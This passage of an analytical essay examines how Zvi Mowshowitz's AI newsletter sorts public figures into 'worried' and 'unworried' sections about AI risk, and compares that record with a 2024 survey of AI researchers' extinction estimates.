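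How notable a statement has to be for inclusion has also changed. In AI #37 Mowshowitz promised to "raise the threshold for inclusion or extended discussion substantially going forward". He added "and this time I mean it", so he had probably tried before. The worried section had about ten entries in AI #14, two in AI #37, five in AI #68 and three in AI #117. The shortest of these four sections is in the issue where he made the promise, so the promise may not explain the drop.

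In AI #14, Mowshowitz had given another reason the worried section might shrink. He had just written four long posts on the probability of doom for a contest, and said he hoped to move the focus off doom for a while. If the section did shrink that summer, it may have been more because he was tired of the subject than because anyone had become less worried.

A preference for news creates a subtler bias, which makes opinion look less stable than it is. In *AI #68* Mowshowitz decided to include further reactions to SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, only if they were real news or "genuinely new takes". He made that rule for one bill, but any weekly editor works a bit like this. A scientist who has a dramatic change of heart merits more entries than one who says the same thing every year for a decade.

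### Statements that end up elsewhere

Mowshowitz tends to cover the biggest warnings outside the section, as he did with the 2023 statement. In *AI #195*, from November 2026, he wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued. Paul Christiano had warned about this on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, and Mowshowitz gave the interview its own post. Two weeks later, in *AI #197*, he pointed readers to separate coverage of Amodei's essay on slowing the frontier. The worried section of *AI #196*, the issue between them, included Suleyman.

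Politicians, too, often appear outside the two sections. In AI #37, Mowshowitz put Barack Obama under "In Other AI News". He thought Obama was worried about nearer-term harms and didn't understand the existential ones. In AI #117, he was so pleased that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario about how superintelligence might arrive, that he gave Vance a separate section. Obama and Vance probably matter more to a study of elite opinion than anyone in the table's 2023 and 2025 rows.

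Dismissals move around as well. The novelist David Brin argued in 2025 that AIs would keep each other in check if people gave them good incentives, and he called the fear of AI the "Great Big AI Panic of 2025". AI #117 has no unworried section, but it has a long and irritated reply to Brin under another heading. Mowshowitz said there was no panic, and that if anything 2023 had had more of one. (This is itself a claim about a trend in opinion, and he gave no figures for it.)

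Several other 2025 issues have neither heading in its usual place. One of them, *AI #123*, gave Marcus his own section, and another, *AI #132 Part 2*, included Hinton in its list of the week's audio.

### A survey of researchers

Grace, whose Time article opened the worried section of AI #14, also led a survey of AI researchers in late 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. When the question specified humans' failure to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10%.

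Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the researchers surveyed gave a chance of at least 10%. Mowshowitz has said that 10% is worried enough, so by that number alone they would count as worried. Counting the names under his headings could not have produced this estimate. The match isn't exact, because the survey question includes permanent loss of power as well as death, and because he also expects the worried to think that humanity has to act.

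Lists of famous people's estimates show numbers far above the survey's 5%. *On AI Doom*, a newsletter post, gives Elon Musk's estimate of extinction as 20% and Hinton's as 50%. It has Amodei at 25%, but for a "really, really bad outcome", which covers more than extinction. Prominent people may be more worried than their colleagues, but it is at least as likely that people with high numbers get asked for them more often. The same post puts the median AI researcher above 10% "and rising", without naming a survey.

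Even an exact estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone doesn't settle which heading a person belongs under. In AI #117, Flo Crivello, who founded an AI company, described recurring conversations with friends who say they're on the optimistic side, then put that chance at 10–20%. Their estimates would be well above the median researcher's in a survey. If Mowshowitz quoted them calling themselves optimists, they could easily end up among the unworried.

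The survey has weaknesses too. Researchers chose whether to answer, and the results are now three years old, so they can't show whether the average researcher's views changed when Coxon and Hubinger spoke out. Unlike the survey, Mowshowitz's record names people, and it covers the weeks when they were arguing.
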